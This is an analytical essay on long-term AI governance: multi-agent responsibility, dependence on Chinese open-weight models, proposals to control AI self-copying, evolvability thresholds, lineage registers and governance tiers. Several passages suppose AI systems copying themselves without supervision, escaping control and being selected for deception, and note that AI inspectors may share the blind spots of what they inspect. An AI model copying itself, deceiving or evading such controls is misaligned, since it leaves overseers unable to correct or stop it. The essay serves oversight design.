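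People could also reduce the variety of disturbances by setting common standards, or increase the variety of responses by using AI inspectors. But AI inspectors need inspecting too, and they may share the blind spots of the systems they inspect. Ashby's law also gives only the minimum variety of responses needed, and an inspector who has the right remedy available may still choose the wrong one. Governments cannot use the law to calculate how many inspectors to hire, because nobody has a list of all the ways AI systems can fail.

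### Who answers for what several agents do

Responsibility becomes less clear when agents belong to different owners. Suppose a hospital's agent orders a drug, a supplier's agent substitutes another brand, and a courier's agent delays the delivery to save fuel. The patient gets the drug too late. Each agent followed its instructions, and each company's records show only part of what happened.

In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe four practices that get harder in such cases. Attribution means finding out which agents and owners caused an outcome, and sometimes there is no single fault to find. Authorisation means making sure that every agent, including any that other agents create, has permission for what it does. Oversight requires that people can follow events and step in, but a failure can spread through many agents faster than anyone can react. Evaluation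 means checking that a system is fit for its purpose, and it has to cover the whole group because agents that are safe separately may not be safe together.

Managers have long dealt with some of these problems among people, for example by not letting the person who requests a large payment approve it. Other remedies, such as the threat of dismissal, do not transfer, since an agent that exists for ten minutes has no reason to fear it. Running many copies of one agent also creates a risk that a workforce of independently minded people does not, because any flaw in the agent appears in every copy.

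These are mostly problems of the near future. In 2026, the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Their customer-facing agents usually had narrow jobs, and often only one was active at a time.

### Systems that outlive the people who understood them

If five engineers understand an AI system, and each has a 10% chance of leaving every year, the chance that all five will have left within 20 years is about 52%. Replacements can learn from documents and from the system itself, but only if someone pays for this while the system still seems to be working.

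Governments have already had this problem with ordinary software. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language designed in 1959, because a surge in unemployment claims was straining the state's old computers. People can at least read COBOL code, whereas an old AI model would consist of billions of numbers, and its developers might never have fully understood it.

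A system can also become hard to remove because so much depends on it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) raised this danger in a report on Chinese open-weight models in American companies. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee had warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the warning that if companies come to depend on the models in the same way, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

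Nobody knows how widely American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But Uren (2026) points out in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that companies can also run such models on their own computers, and OpenRouter has no record of that use. Uren finds the chairs vague about the security risks. They warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but the same is true of any other AI system. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the chairs that it treats everything the models produce as untrusted.

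The comparison with network equipment fits some uses of AI better than others. Replacing a phone mast takes a crew and a crane, but a company that uses a model through a standard interface may be able to switch to another in days. Switching would be harder for Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, because it built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and would have to rebuild it on a different base. The company is considering moving away from Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. A model inside thousands of pumps or pacemakers would be much harder to replace, wherever it came from.

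Variety can make it easier for people to withdraw a faulty lineage of AI systems, because another may be ready to do its work. But it makes this harder if each lineage has its own formats and habits, so that none can replace another.

### Central control of AI reproduction

In the strictest proposal, Müller and colleagues want people to control when AI systems can copy themselves, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that they do not favour deception. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that this control over reproduction would have to be centralised and "absolute and complete". The researchers think any weaker control would select for systems that escape it.

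The history of smallpox shows how hard it is to control every copy of something. After smallpox was eradicated, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials of it that probably dated from the 1950s. Model weights are much easier to copy than a virus, and many thousands of people have already downloaded open-weight models.

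Complete control would also have to survive every change of government. An authority with a 1% chance of losing control in any year would have only about a 5% chance of keeping it for 300 years. A change in a system's owner would matter less if the authority's permission applied to the system and not to the company. Improvements in computers would be a bigger problem, because smaller and cheaper machines could then run the systems the authority was trying to contain.

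Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. But this argument also applies to giving one authority complete power over AI reproduction, where the worst outcome is that a tyrant takes over the authority. A single authority with a single test could also make all approved systems alike, and they would then all share its blind spots.

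Several independent authorities that each had to approve the most dangerous systems would be harder to capture than a single one. They would also be slower, and a country that left the arrangement could undo much of its effect. This kind of control could plausibly last for centuries in some countries, but that is much less time than Müller and colleagues ask for.

### Thresholds for evolvability

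Rana and Singh take up the idea of genetic material and try to turn it into rules that an inspector could apply. Current regulation mostly asks what an AI system is for and how capable it is. They want regulators to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" If it shows enough of the five properties they list, such as unaided copying and changes that later versions inherit, it should face stricter conditions before release:

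- it must not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision
- each variant must carry a digital signature and be revocable
- it must run in a closed environment, with independent records of its riskiest actions
- it must pass shutdown tests, agreed in advance, in unfamiliar conditions

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. One candidate would be the average number of working copies that each copy produces without human help. After ten generations, a hundred escaped copies would shrink to about 35 if that average were 0.9, or grow to about 259 if it were 1.1. Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases, but they can count patients, whereas nobody can yet reliably count unauthorised copies.

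The five properties should still apply after most changes in technology, because copying, inheritance and selection mean the same thing for any kind of system. A threshold based on computing power, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The conditions for release depend more on present technology. The term "cloud computers" may mean nothing in 2326, and faster computers could break today's digital signatures long before then.

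Changes of owner would cause trouble unless the law settled in advance who inherits the power to revoke a company's variants, for example when the company goes bankrupt. A new government could also raise the thresholds, especially if companies threatened to move to a country with looser ones. The inspection method, which other countries and later governments could copy, is therefore more likely to last than any fixed set of limits.

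### Registers of lineages and agents

Both central control and thresholds require somebody to know which systems exist. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Reid and colleagues list registers of agents' identities among the foundations for other controls. The House chairs put one group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Reuters reports that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

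Registers have lasted for centuries more often than most institutions have. English parishes have recorded baptisms, marriages and burials since 1538, through several changes of official religion and a civil war, although many registers have gaps in the 1640s and 1650s. The registers lasted partly because families needed them to prove marriages and inheritances. AI owners would have a similar reason to keep a register up to date if they could not sell or insure a system without an entry in it. Each buyer would also have a reason to correct the entry.

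Obsolete technology is a greater danger to registers than politics. Historians can still read the Domesday Book, a survey of England from 1086. In 1986 the BBC published a modern version on laser discs, but within about fifteen years hardly any machines could play them, and specialists had to rescue the contents. An AI register would need to be copied regularly into new formats and to include a plain description of each system that readers could understand without running the system.

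Inspectors can use a register of AI systems' lineages to find which other systems have inherited a newly discovered flaw. This becomes more useful as lineages branch, because after fifty generations nobody would remember that a pump controller and a medical assistant had a common ancestor. Regulators could also use the register to choose monitors that are not closely related to the systems they watch, though models with no common ancestor can share errors too. A register cannot stop a dangerous system, and it will not include systems whose owners are hiding them.

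### Governance tiers and agents without owners

Reid and colleagues divide the use of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Typical source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | Unexpected behaviour and errors that spread |
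| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | The shared framework vouches for members | Conflicting incentives and agents that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Open environments | Nobody, apart from voluntary standards | Agents verify one another, or do not trust at all | Unknown partners and the behaviour of whole populations |

A bank that runs all its own agents can stop them itself. If its agents trade on a shared marketplace, it may need the marketplace to block somebody else's agent. On the open internet, it can protect itself but may have nobody to complain to. These tiers show who can act, and Reid and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of controls to each organisation.

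The tiers could remain a useful way to sort problems through almost any change of government or technology, because there will always be a difference between one authority, several that agree, and none. Particular arrangements within the tiers change more easily. If two companies merge, agents that worked under shared rules come under one owner. If a marketplace closes, its members' agents may suddenly have no common rules, even though the agents themselves have not changed.

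Reid and colleagues assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in every interaction. Over centuries, owners will go bankrupt and countries will break up, and some agents may keep working with nobody in charge. The rule that somebody must answer for each agent would then fail in the cases where people most needed it.

A partial solution would be to require AI companies to deposit the money, documents and access codes needed to shut down their agents. US federal law has placed a similar requirement on surface coal mining companies since 1977. They must post a bond before they start mining, so that there is money to restore the land if they disappear. Whoever held an AI company's deposit would have to last as long as its agents, or pass the deposit on to someone who could still use it.
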